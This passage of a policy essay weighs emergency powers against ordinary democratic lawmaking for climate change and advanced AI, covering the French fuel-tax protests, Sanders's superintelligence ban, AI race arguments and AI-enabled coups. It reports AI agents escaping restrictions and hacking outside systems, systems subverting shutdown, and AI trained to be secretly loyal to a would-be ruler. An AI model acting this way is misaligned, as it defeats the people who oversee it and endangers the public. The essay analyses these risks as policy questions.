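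Other experiments found more benefit from procedure. Vittori et al. (2024) tested reactions to divisive policies in Italy and found that some procedures left people who disliked the outcome as satisfied as some of those who liked it. *Scaling up* (Germann et al., 2022) reports an Irish experiment that varied whether a group of citizens had deliberated before the final decision. The group's involvement made people more willing to accept an unwelcome result, but mainly when its recommendation became law. A government that consults people and then ignores them may therefore gain little acceptance for its decision.

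In 2022 Luxembourg's government asked 100 randomly selected people to recommend climate policies. Paulis, Pilet and colleagues (2025), in *When climate assemblies call for stringent climate mitigation policies*, asked 1,777 other residents about five of the stricter proposals. Agreement with a proposal was the best predictor of accepting it, but opponents were more willing to accept a proposal if they thought such assemblies were a fair way to decide. The researchers could not assign these opinions at random, so people who were already more accommodating may simply have been more positive about both the assemblies and the proposals.

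*Effect of accumulated losses on perceptions of legitimacy* finds that repeated losses can persuade people that the system is rigged, even when the procedures are democratic. This matters for climate policy because it involves many decisions over many years, and several of them may hurt the same rural drivers or coal towns.

### The French fuel tax

France introduced a carbon tax in 2014 at €7 per tonne of carbon dioxide. By 2018 it had reached €44.60, and the government planned to raise it to €86.20 by 2022. In November 2018 more than 280,000 people, many wearing the yellow safety vests that French motorists must carry, blocked roads and roundabouts across the country in protest. Most of the public supported them at first, and by the end of the year the government had abandoned the planned increases.

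Mittiga uses this case as evidence that democracy obstructs climate policy. A government facing an urgent danger had adopted a measure that economists widely recommend, but public anger stopped it. Critics of technocratic government argue instead that people protested because the policy was imposed without their consent.

The French parliament approved the fuel tax increases in the 2018 budget, so the government had not suspended any democratic procedure. The vote made the tax lawful but didn't persuade people that it was fair. The same budget replaced the general wealth tax with a narrower tax on property, and most of the extra fuel revenue went into general spending. A carbon tax by itself also takes a larger share of income from poor households than from rich ones.

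Emergency powers probably would not have helped either. In October 2019 Ecuador's president, Lenín Moreno, ended fuel subsidies by decree. When protests began he declared a state of emergency, but he still withdrew the decree within two weeks. Iran raised petrol prices the following month and kept them high. Its security forces killed more than 300 people while suppressing the protests, according to Amnesty International. Neither government was acting mainly for the climate, but both cases suggest that a government without public consent may have to choose between retreat and violence.

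There is better evidence for the objection that the French simply misunderstood the policy. Douenne and Fabre (2022), in *Yellow Vests, Pessimistic Beliefs, and Carbon Tax Aversion*, surveyed more than 3,000 people in early 2019 about a different design. Petrol would cost 11 cents more per litre, and the government would return all the revenue equally, giving each adult €110 a year. They calculated that 70 per cent of households would gain money, but only 14 per cent of respondents thought theirs would. Only 17 per cent thought the policy would work against pollution and climate change, and 10 per cent approved of it.

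These beliefs affected people's support. Douenne and Fabre randomly varied the income limit for receiving the payment, so that similar respondents were eligible under one version of the policy and not under another. From this they estimated that being convinced of a personal gain made someone 50 percentage points more likely to accept the tax. But respondents, especially those who already opposed the policy, tended to dismiss good news about it and accept bad news.

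Douenne and Fabre suggest that earlier reforms which people saw as unfair may have made them suspicious of a fair one. If so, the original tax made it harder to win support for a better version. The suspicion may have been temporary. In surveys before and after the protests, about half of the public accepted an unspecified increase in the carbon tax. The question was different, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but a proposal that fails in one year may succeed in another. The French also supported other climate policies even as they rejected this tax. They strongly supported public investment and preferred subsidies and standards to taxes.

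### Response risk

Measures against a catastrophe can themselves cause harm, which Cremer and Kemp call response risk. Examples include entrenchment, abuse and lost trust, but a response can also cause harm when nobody misuses power. Suppose governments cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere while greenhouse gases keep building up. If a nuclear war or solar flare then stopped the spraying for long enough, decades of masked warming would arrive within a short time, adding to the damage from the first disaster.

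Cremer and Kemp think the response to nuclear weapons is the best evidence of how governments react to an existential threat. The United States gave one person, the president, the power to order a nuclear attack, and built an unprecedented system of military secrecy. They conclude that the country became less democratic but not necessarily safer. Nobody can say whether shared control would have made war more or less likely, so the case is better evidence that these measures weakened democracy than that they failed to improve safety.

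Cremer and Kemp object to letting the small group that studies existential risk decide which response risks are worth taking. They say the field's most influential approach combines three contested beliefs: that humanity should develop into more capable "posthuman" beings, that we should maximise total well-being, and that effects on the distant future can outweigh almost everything else. In one survey, fewer than a quarter of philosophers favoured consequentialism, the family of theories that includes the second belief. These beliefs can change what counts as a danger. People who want a posthuman future see slowing technology as a risk, while others think the risk is in speeding it up.

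Some critics of bypassing the public accept that an unpopular belief may be true. They argue that when moral and factual uncertainty is this great, relying on one group's answer is dangerous, and the people who would bear the risk should help decide. They expect democracy to act as a fail-safe, because voters are unlikely to approve a plan that sacrifices many of them for a speculative benefit. It is plausible that voters would protect themselves in this way, but less plausible that they would protect foreigners and future generations.

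Cremer and Kemp also argue that democracies make fewer mistakes, citing models by Lu Hong and Scott Page in which diverse groups solve problems better than groups of the best individuals. But the problem-solvers in these models share a goal and recognise a better solution when they see one. People who disagree about humanity's future don't share a goal, and the French survey shows how readily people can reject a solution that would benefit them.

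### When experts are right

Experts are sometimes right when the public is wrong, and the public's mistake can be deadly. Germany closed its last nuclear power stations in 2023, after decades of public opposition, while it was still burning coal. Because of air pollution, coal is far more dangerous than nuclear power per unit of electricity. A defender of expert rule can fairly ask why people should die because a majority misjudged a risk that specialists understood.

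The argument for bypassing the public is strongest on factual questions that experts can check. Economists can judge whether a household would gain from a carbon dividend more accurately than the household can. No comparable expertise exists for deciding how much freedom a country should give up for a slightly lower chance of disaster. Song Jian's group, which helped bring about China's one-child policy, presented a choice about what families should sacrifice as if mathematics had settled it.

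A government that is right about a policy still needs people to cooperate with it. If only 14 per cent of people believe they will gain from a tax, a government that correctly expects more people to gain still has to collect it from the other 86 per cent and face them at the next election. Information campaigns may not help much, since Douenne and Fabre found that accurate information changed people's beliefs only slightly. They still recommend explaining the policy, along with building public transport and other alternatives first, so that people can see a benefit before they pay more.

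### False alarms and missed deadlines

Most warnings of unlikely disasters will turn out to be false alarms. If a forecaster correctly gives ten different disasters a 10 per cent chance each, then on average nine will not happen. Successful prevention also leaves no disaster to see, so people may conclude that the forecaster was wrong and ignore the next warning.

The best evidence on whether false alarms make people less likely to heed later warnings comes from weather warnings. The economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter studied American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 and found that expected deaths were 12 to 29 per cent higher where the false-alarm rate was one standard deviation higher, a typical difference between areas. In the summer of 1996, officials ordered people on the coast of the Carolinas to evacuate for two hurricanes. The first caused less damage than feared in many places,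 but Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter found that this had little influence on whether residents left before the second.

People seem to tolerate false alarms better when they know how uncertain the forecast is. In an experiment by Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn, participants decided whether to treat a town's roads against ice, using advice that was sometimes wrong. Slightly reducing the number of false alarms made no significant difference, but telling participants the probability of frost led them to follow the advice more often and make better decisions. A leader asking for emergency powers has an incentive to leave out the probability, because a 10 per cent chance of disaster sounds like a weak reason to suspend democratic procedures.

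Weather warnings require little of people, though, and a false alarm probably does more damage when the response was more disruptive. In 1976 American officials feared a swine flu pandemic and vaccinated about 45 million people. The pandemic never came, and the government stopped the programme after some of those vaccinated developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare form of paralysis. The extra risk was only about one case per 100,000 people, but without a pandemic there was no visible benefit to weigh against it. No one has comparable data on how people respond to a second warning after a government suspended elections or closed a parliament for the first.

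There is also little direct evidence about missed deadlines, although many climate warnings have included them. In 1989 Noel Brown, a United Nations environment official, said that governments had ten years to solve the greenhouse effect before it went beyond human control. Critics still quote the remark to mock newer warnings. In 2018 the UN's climate panel reported that emissions would have to fall about 45 per cent below their 2010 level by 2030 to keep warming to 1.5°C with little or no overshoot, and politicians and campaigners turned this into "12 years to save the planet". The date comes from a temperature target, and harm increases with each fraction of a degree of warming, both below and above that target. People who took the slogan literally may decide in 2030 that the danger was invented, or that it is too late to act.

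## The argument applied to advanced AI

Many researchers fear that companies will soon build superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly every mental task, and that people will lose control of it. No such catastrophe has happened, so the case for acting early rests on forecasts, from which people draw very different conclusions about who should have power.

Some want the government to be able to stop or slow AI. Geoghegan wanted the president to put government directors on the boards of AI companies, and is unusual in asking for emergency powers to do it. Others want the government to build superintelligence before a rival country does, through a crash programme like the one that produced the atomic bomb. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for this in 2024. Still others expect any law to be out of date by the time it passes,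 and partly for that reason would leave the decisions to the companies, which is roughly what has happened in the United States.

Most people who call AI an emergency, however, ask for ordinary legislation.

### Sanders's appeal to Congress

On 2 December 2026 Sanders told the Senate that AI was a national emergency that "demands immediate and bold action from Congress", as Gioino reports. He wanted Congress to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence by statute. He was not asking for emergency powers, which only President Trump could have claimed.

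*Bernie Sanders to declare AI a national emergency* (Curi, 2026) reports that Sanders's prepared remarks cited the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio on the risk of extinction, as well as warnings about losing control of AI from industry insiders, including Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Sanders accepted that these fears might prove misplaced, but said, "I would rather be safe than sorry" (Giella, 2026, *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*).

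The precautionary principle would be a poor reason to suspend democratic procedures, because a cautious person should also worry about a president who never gives emergency powers back. It is a better reason to pass a law, which a later Congress can repeal.

Sanders had already introduced the law he wanted, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which he and Representative Greg Casar announced in early September. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), this made him the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as any system that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The definition also covers any system able to plan and carry out "the disempowerment of humanity", for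 example by overthrowing the American government. A company that broke the ban would face the "corporate death penalty", and a person could go to prison for up to 20 years.

The bill would also pause work on systems trained with 10^25 or more operations, as Stan (2026) explains in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*. OpenAI probably passed that level with GPT-4, released in 2023, so the pause would cover nearly every leading model in development. The pause would start immediately and last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, companies would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI.

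The pause therefore has no end date. If Congress later refused to fund the department, or a president never filled its posts, the pause could become permanent without anyone voting for that. The delay would hurt companies most, and elections, courts and free speech would continue as before, so it is much less dangerous than an emergency decree with no end date. But the missing end date is the same drafting fault that critics found in Hungary's pandemic law.

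The broad definitions would also give the new department wide discretion. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits they want to ban. The September announcement, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, gives this objection some support. In it, Sen. Bernie Sanders's office said that the act would ban systems with dangerous abilities such as subverting shutdown commands, and that more than 1,000 of OpenAI's AI agents had got onto the internet by themselves in July and worked together to break the company's restrictions. Sanders and Casar could reply that this is why they want the law. Their summary also says that the department would supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, so a company might be able to repair a dangerous model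 instead of destroying it.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticises AI companies, accepts much of the case for urgency but does not support Sanders and Casar's bill. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) writes that the world may need a temporary pause, perhaps for several years, and certainly needs an AI agency. He opposes a permanent ban by one country alone. Sanders and Casar do want international agreements, but the American ban and pause would not depend on them.

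In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed an immediate halt to new AI data centres until strong national safeguards were in place. The aim was "to give democracy a chance to catch up" (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026). People who argue from urgency usually treat the arrival of the danger as fixed and want governments to move faster. A legislature can try to delay the danger from AI instead, because only a few companies are building the technology. But it still has to pass one law quickly to do so, and so far Congress has not.

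### Executive power over AI

In October 2023, President Biden used the Defense Production Act, an emergency-related statute, to regulate AI without declaring an emergency. His executive order covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the level in Sanders's bill. Companies had to tell the government about their plans for training such a model, how they protected it from theft, and how it performed in safety tests. The order did not let the government stop anyone from training or releasing a model.

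Even this modest use of the act was controversial and short-lived. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, before the Commerce Department had finalized the detailed reporting rules it had proposed. Biden had avoided the delay of passing a statute, but a statute would have been harder to undo, because Trump would have needed Congress to repeal it.

On the same day, Trump declared a national energy emergency, partly to supply the electricity that new technology would need. The two presidents used much the same legal tools for opposite purposes.

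An emergency power to stop AI by decree would belong to whoever is president. Geoghegan was writing in 2023, when Biden was president. If his plan were still in force, Trump would now be choosing the government's directors on the boards of OpenAI and its rivals. Kornbluh reports that Trump said in China that the United States opposes "anything to control" AI. People who think AI is about to cause a catastrophe therefore have a practical reason, as well as a democratic one, to appeal to Congress.

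The Civitas Institute also gives a legal reason for leaving the decision to Congress. It points out that Congress has held dozens, if not hundreds, of hearings on AI since 2022 and has chosen not to act, and argues that "inaction is not an invitation for a presidential response". It relies on Justice Robert Jackson's opinion in the steel seizure case that a president's power is weakest when he acts against the expressed or implied will of Congress. It asks Congress to pass a law that makes the vetting of AI models mandatory. Critics of presidential vetting and supporters of a superintelligence ban thus agree that Congress should decide, though they want quite different laws.

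China has gone further in treating AI as a possible cause of emergencies. Its National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026). In April 2025 President Xi Jinping called for systems for technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. In September a national standards committee published guidelines that apply the four phases of China's emergency law to AI services. Under the guidelines, providers should prepare for incidents, monitor for early signs, respond quickly and then review what they did. The guidelines also sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity.

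China is a useful test of whether an executive with few constraints acts faster against catastrophic AI risks, because Xi does not need an emergency to bypass an opposition. The evidence is mixed. Since 2023, China has required many AI services to register and pass a security assessment before release, and the American government had no comparable requirement at the time. But Zhang and colleagues find that Chinese rules mainly target harmful content and ordinary security problems, and that measures to prevent catastrophes remain underdeveloped. They recommend that China require developers to test models for dangerous abilities and commit in advance to safeguards for models that cross set thresholds.

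California already had a law of this kind. Its governor vetoed a stricter bill in 2024 and signed a new one in September 2025. Since January 2026, large developers there have had to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. They must also report an incident within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's governor signed a similar law in December 2025. These laws let developers write their own plans, so they may prove weak. But two elected legislatures passed them by ordinary procedure, and in this respect they moved ahead of China's central government.

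### Leaving the decision to companies

When Congress delays legislation on AI, it in effect lets companies decide how fast to develop AI, how much to test it and when to release it. Unlike a government using emergency powers, the companies don't have to suspend any procedure or prove that there is an emergency, because no general federal law restricts these decisions.

Leaving decisions to companies has some advantages. The engineers who build a model know far more about it than legislators do, and a company can stop a training run the same day it decides to. In 2023 Anthropic said it would pause scaling up or releasing models if they outpaced its safeguards, and Meta and OpenAI made similar promises in 2025, according to Sen. Bernie Sanders's office. The office added that none of the three had taken meaningful steps to back up these promises.

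On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia jointly renewed their promises by signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the accord as a one-page document that calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and oversight by independent board members. Trump called it "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution, but it creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*).

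This accord leaves the signatories to decide what happens when someone breaks it, which a constitution would normally set out. It does mention future "laws or regulations", and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reports that the White House was considering whether to make the commitments binding. Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start".

The efficacy premise looks weak when applied to companies. They know more than a legislature, but they lose money and market share if they slow down and their rivals do not. On the day of the signing, Basu recounts, the New York Times reported that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Investors had just learned from a leaked prospectus that Anthropic thought its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".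 A company can sincerely believe in these risks and still think that stopping alone would only give the lead to a less careful rival.

Congress can stop leaving decisions to AI companies whenever it has the votes to regulate them, but it may be unable to contain the consequences if a company has already lost control of a model or released one that anyone can copy.

### How much time is left

Expert forecasts about AI differ so much that people can use them to support almost any view of the time premise. Kornbluh reports that Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher on OpenAI's board, recently warned of "a meaningful risk" of an AI takeover within six to twelve months. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI would transform society over decades, because people and organisations are slow to change how they work.

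Surveys also show wide disagreement. In late 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. The combined forecast gave a 10 per cent chance by 2027 and a 50 per cent chance by 2047. They asked other participants when machines could take over every occupation, and that combined forecast gave a 50 per cent chance by 2116. A change of wording that should have made little difference moved the date by 69 years, so neither date is a reliable guide for a government. The median researcher gave a 5 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction, or something similarly bad and permanent, within a century.

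In a 2022 tournament held by the Forecasting Research Institute, AI specialists gave a median chance of 3 per cent that AI would drive humanity extinct by 2100. Superforecasters, who have an excellent record of predicting world events, gave 0.38 per cent. Both groups underestimated how quickly AI would improve. The specialists gave an 8.6 per cent chance, and the superforecasters 2.3 per cent, that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did that July. They may still be right about extinction, since a system can be very good at mathematics without being dangerous, but governments should be wary of relying on them for how much time is left.

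AI may also be speeding up its own development. Kornbluh cites a finding by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before, mainly because AI is doing more of the work. If this continues, forecasts based on the past rate of progress will give dates for advanced AI that are too late.

The disagreement greatly affects the value of speed. Suppose an executive order could take effect six months sooner than a statute. For someone who puts the chance of losing control at 20 per cent a year, those six months carry a risk of about 10.6 per cent. For someone who spreads a 5 per cent risk evenly over a century, the risk is about 0.026 per cent, roughly 400 times smaller. The second figure is probably too low or too high for the next few years, depending on when dangerous systems arrive, and nobody knows which. Both figures are upper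 limits on what speed could gain, because they assume the order would remove the risk completely.

On the higher estimate, an executive order could pass the break-even rule even if it carried a serious risk of entrenchment. On the lower estimate, it would fail if it added a 0.06 per cent chance of an outcome half as bad as extinction. A leader's case for emergency powers over AI therefore depends on which experts are right, and pointing out that experts are worried is not enough.

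Timing is only part of the problem in the United States. Congress has discussed AI for four years, so its failure to act looks more like refusal or deadlock than a lack of time. LawAI's *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws* attributes the inaction to polarisation and the difficulty of reaching a deal acceptable to industry and the other interest groups. The public seems more willing to act. Giella cites a Politico poll in which about two in three Americans saw at least a "moderate" risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity. In the November 2026 elections, voters also approved 46 of 47 measures to restrict data centres.

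These results don't amount to a mandate for Sanders's bill. Many people oppose data centres because of noise or electricity prices, and 70 per cent of Americans oppose having one built in their own area, according to a Gallup poll that Giella also cites. Still, the results suggest that voters are not the main obstacle to stricter AI rules, whereas they have often rejected climate policies themselves. Elections can also help break a deadlock. Gioino notes that Sanders's bill has not moved since it went to a Senate committee in September, but that Sanders plans to bring it back in January, when Democrats will control both houses.

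### A Manhattan Project for AI

The argument for concentrating power to build AI starts from the claim that the first country to develop superintelligence would gain a military advantage decisive enough to defeat even a nuclear-armed rival. Aschenbrenner compared superintelligence to nuclear weapons and wrote that those who had it would "wield complete dominance over those who don't". If so, an American government could not let China develop it first. In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to develop AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.

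Supporters of a national project also argue that it would be safer than competition between companies. They say a government can protect secrets better than a start-up, and a single project has no domestic rival to race. Aschenbrenner added that a country a year or two ahead could slow down at the most dangerous stage without losing its lead, while one only a month or two ahead could not. This is a more serious case for efficacy than the usual complaint that parliaments are slow, because it explains how concentrating power might reduce the danger.

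Congress could create a national project by statute, as the commission asked, without suspending democratic procedures. But the original Manhattan Project shows how a race can sideline a legislature even when no procedure is suspended. The project cost about $2 billion, and most members of Congress voted for the money without knowing what it was for. In 1943 Senator Harry Truman, who was investigating waste in war spending, dropped an inquiry into the project at the request of the secretary of war. He learned the details only after he became president in April 1945, less than four months before he used the bomb.

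In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the assumptions used to justify a race to superintelligence are reasons not to race. They assume that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and want above all to survive. A country that tried to win the race would then have to overcome three dangers.

The first danger is war. If the United States were about to gain the ability to disarm China and Russia, both would have a strong reason to stop it, perhaps by sabotaging or bombing data centres. The second is loss of control. An AI able to overpower the Chinese army could presumably overpower the American one too. It would also have to improve extremely fast to give a decisive advantage before rivals caught up, which would leave little time to check that it was safe. The third is tyranny at home. Whoever controlled the system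 would have more power than Congress or the courts could easily restrain, and the race would have pushed them to build it quickly and in secret.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that governments face a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In a trust dilemma, each side does best if both hold back, and races only because it fears that the other will. The invented numbers below illustrate a trust dilemma. Higher numbers are better for the United States.

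| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States holds back | 10 | 0 |
| United States races | 6 | 3 |

If the United States thinks there is a chance q that China will hold back, holding back is worth 10q on average and racing is worth 6q + 3(1 − q). Holding back is better when q is more than 3/7, or about 43 per cent. Inspections that raised American confidence from 30 to 60 per cent would therefore be enough to reverse the decision. In a prisoner's dilemma, no amount of confidence would do this. The two sides disagree mainly about whether a country that raced alone could expect to win safely, which would make the 6 higher than the 10.

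Katzke and Futerman have the stronger argument on that point against anyone who shares their assumptions. They take no position on how likely loss of control is, but someone who expects a machine to defeat superpowers can hardly treat losing control of it as a minor risk. Their reply is weaker against people who expect AI to bring gradual military advantages. Such people have less reason to race for superintelligence, though they may still want to stay ahead of China in general.

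The proposed solution is harder to accept. Katzke and Futerman expect a project to build superintelligence to be easy to distinguish from civilian AI, which would make an agreement easier to verify. That seems doubtful now that companies sell their most capable models to the public and train them in the same data centres that serve ordinary customers. Inspectors might be able to count chips and measure how much computing a training run used, but it would be harder for them to judge what a company meant to build.

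The trust dilemma also helps explain Marcus's objection to the Sanders bill. A country that unilaterally bans superintelligence risks the worst outcome in the table, while a pause linked to an agreement could lead to the best one. But a government that takes emergency powers to win the race makes an agreement less likely, because it gives its rival a reason to do the same.

### Rulers who need fewer people

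Emergency rule has often ended, or failed to begin, because people refused to cooperate. When Wolfgang Kapp and a group of army officers seized Berlin in March 1920, civil servants ignored their orders, the central bank refused to give them money, and workers called a general strike. The coup collapsed within days. Security forces' hesitation also helped defeat martial law in South Korea in 2024.

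AI could remove this protection. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought, argues that sufficiently advanced AI would let a very small group, or even one person, seize power in an established democracy. A head of government could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obeyed only him. The head of an AI project could train systems to be secretly loyal to him, so that military robots passed every security test and later turned on the government. A few people with exclusive access to the best systems could use them to design weapons, break into computers and plan a takeover with a skill nobody else could match.

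Suppose a ruler's unlawful order will succeed only if everyone needed to carry it out complies, and each person independently has a 10 per cent chance of refusing. If the order needs 20 people, the chance that all of them comply is 0.9^20, or about 12 per cent. If AI does most of the work and the order needs only three people, the chance rises to about 73 per cent. Real decisions are not independent, because soldiers watch what their comrades do. One refusal may lead to many, or a few arrests may frighten everyone into obedience. In either case, the ruler is safer with fewer people to persuade.

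In *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2025) sees a similar danger in the lawful growth of executive power. He argues that human limitations still constrained earlier expansions of presidential power and that AI removes those constraints. A president who wanted to monitor every critic once needed thousands of people to read the files, and some of them might have objected or talked to a journalist.

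AI might also make entrenchment last longer. Stalin's and Mao's regimes softened after they died. A regime that used an AI system to enforce its ruler's wishes might not, because the system would not age or tire and its goals would not quietly change. In terms of the break-even rule, AI could raise both the chance of entrenchment and how bad it would be.

There is no historical evidence of AI-enabled coups, and the argument depends on systems that can replace soldiers and administrators much more fully than today's can. AI might even make coups harder. If developers trained military and government systems to refuse unlawful orders, no commander could use bribes or threats to change how they behaved. But the systems could be retrained, so this protection would depend on who controlled their training and who could inspect it. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that outsiders audit AI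 systems for hidden loyalties and that governments buy AI for critical tasks from several independent suppliers. They also want developers to share their most powerful systems with more than one institution, so that no leader has exclusive use of them.

The risk of entrenchment differs greatly among the three proposals for power over AI. A national project carries the greatest risk, especially if it is secret, because it would give the executive control of AI, which makes entrenchment easier. Leaving decisions to companies would spread that control among several owners, though one company could pull far ahead. A power to stop AI is the safest in this respect because it gives the government less to abuse. Enforcing a ban would still require surveillance, but inspecting a limited number of very large data centres is far less intrusive than watching every citizen. Enforcement would have to become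 more intrusive if training a dangerous system became cheap enough to do anywhere.

### Emergency powers before an emergency

Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar who writes about AI, worries about emergency powers even when officials use them for a good purpose. In *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers* (2026), he warns that growing fear of catastrophic AI risks may make it normal for state and federal officials to invoke these powers before an emergency occurs.

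The warning fits Higgs's account of the ratchet effect, since a power used once on the strength of a forecast becomes a precedent for the next forecast. Forecasts of catastrophe are also more common than catastrophes, so a rule that let officials act on predictions alone would apply much more often. There are already signs of this. Geoghegan relied on a 5 per cent estimate of extinction, and Trump's energy emergency rested partly on forecasts of electricity demand. But Biden never declared an AI emergency, and most people who now use the word "emergency" want a statute, so Frazier's warning describes a real temptation more than an established practice.

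Officials who wait for an emergency may act too late, so it makes sense to prepare for one before declaring it. A legislature can decide in advance what extra powers officials may use and what evidence they need to use them, without activating those powers.

Frazier's *In Event of an (AI) Emergency* (2024) examines clauses in 35 state constitutions that let legislatures keep government running after a disaster. The clauses are based on a Cold War template. Legislatures have rarely used them, and courts have hardly considered what they mean. Frazier wants scholars and lawmakers to settle their scope and duration now, rather than during a calamity caused by AI. The proposal gives emergency authority to legislatures, whereas most writing on the subject concentrates on governors.

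Kornbluh, a former American diplomat and technology policy official, thinks the emergency has already begun, but proposes to respond by changing how Congress writes laws. Congress usually passes a vague statute and leaves an agency to work out the rules, which can take years. Kornbluh argues that industry influence and slow procedures had already weakened this method. The Supreme Court has since let presidents dismiss the heads of most independent agencies and told judges not to defer to agencies' readings of the law. A president who dislikes regulation can therefore prevent much of it by appointing people who won't regulate.

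Kornbluh's remedy is to write clear duties for companies into the statute itself. A developer would have to prove to independent testers that a model met safety standards before releasing it, as a drug company does with a new medicine. A proposal by Senator Mark Kelly would give technical and security agencies six months to set those standards. If an agency missed its deadline, strict default rules would take effect automatically, as Congress arranged for hazardous waste in 1984. The prospect of those rules would give companies a reason to want the agency to finish its work on time. Citizens and state attorneys general could also sue to enforce the law if the federal government would not.

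These are good answers to the complaint that democratic regulation takes too long, because they remove delays without taking away anyone's vote. They may still be too slow if the most alarming forecasts are right. If Congress passed Kelly's plan at the end of January 2027, the standards would be due at the end of July, within the period Christiano warned about. A law could address this with a short pause until the standards were ready, as Sanders and Casar propose, but with a fixed end date.

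Kornbluh's plan would help less if elected officials refuse to act. By her account, the United States government spends about $10 million a year on its AI testing centre, compared with $2.1 billion on overseeing drugs. This difference reflects choices made by Congress and presidents. A new statute would need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both houses. If he vetoed it, an emergency power would not overcome the veto, because he would hold that power.

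## Permanent redesign of democratic institutions

When an emergency power ends on time, responsibility for the danger returns to the institutions that failed to deal with it. People who expect those institutions to keep failing have a reason to change them permanently. Some would reduce the power of ordinary voters, while others think voters already have too little. Any such change raises the questions of whether it would speed up decisions, whether anyone could undo it, and who has the right to introduce it.

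### Rawls and the equal vote

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls imagined people choosing the principles of their society without knowing their own class, talents, beliefs or even generation. Rawls called this the original position and argued that people in it would insist on equal basic liberties, including an equal right to vote and hold office. They would also require fair equality of opportunity and allow only those social and economic inequalities that benefited the worst-off.

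Porter and Gibbons argue that the parties in Rawls's original position have a reason to drop the equal vote. Since the parties might belong to any generation, they would want every earlier generation to have protected humanity's survival. Rawls accepted that people's basic needs must come before liberties they could not otherwise use. Porter and Gibbons doubt that democracy always minimises existential risk. Voters know little about politics, because one vote almost never changes a result and learning takes time. They also cling to mistaken beliefs, partly because changing their minds can lose them friends, and politicians favour benefits that arrive before the next election. Porter and Gibbons conclude that the parties have some reason to let societies experiment with other systems that keep all the remaining liberties, such as epistocracy, which gives better-informed people more power,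 or lottocracy, in which legislators are chosen by lot.

Porter and Gibbons don't claim that either system would work. They also accept that other considerations, such as Rawls's view that an equal vote supports citizens' self-respect, might outweigh their argument.

It is hard to dispute that the parties would care greatly about existential risk, but if they also feared permanent tyranny, they would value a universal right to vote governments out. The claim about voters is true but incomplete, because legislatures sometimes act on dangers that few voters think about. In 2005 the US Congress told NASA to find 90 per cent of near-Earth asteroids at least 140 metres wide by 2020, and in 2022 a NASA spacecraft hit a small asteroid and measurably changed its orbit. However, NASA had found fewer than half of the asteroids Congress specified by the deadline, so the case also gives Porter and Gibbons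 some support.

The weakest point in the argument is the requirement that democracy always minimise existential risk. Porter and Gibbons compare the parties to a gambler who sees a horse with three legs in casts and knows little about the other runners. The gambler has good reason to doubt that this horse will win every race, but no institution could meet that standard. The parties could equally doubt that freedom of conscience always minimises existential risk, and Porter and Gibbons accept that other requirements of justice might have to go for the same reason. The liberties supposed to make their experiments safe are therefore no more secure than the vote.

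The experiments would also be hard to learn from. Ord's estimate of a one-in-six risk over a century is about 0.18 per cent a year. If a new system halved that, nobody would be able to detect the change for generations. Extinction would also strike every country at once, so no country could show that its own system had worked. Researchers would have to rely on indirect measures such as pandemic preparedness, and the standard preparedness indices failed to predict infections during Covid-19.

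An experiment with voting rights may be difficult to end, because the people who lost power can't vote to get it back. Officials in the American South used literacy tests to keep Black citizens from voting until Congress suspended the tests in 1965. Porter and Gibbons would rightly object that those tests violated the equal opportunity they want to preserve. But Black southerners could not vote out the officials who ran the tests, and had to rely on pressure from outside the state governments.

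Late colonial Hong Kong is probably the closest real example of a liberal system without democracy. It had independent courts and a fairly free press, but its people never chose their government. After China imposed a national security law in 2020, they lost much of their freedom of speech and could not reverse this through an election. A fully elected government might not have stopped Beijing either, so the case shows only that liberties without democracy can be fragile.

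### Crowds and reforms

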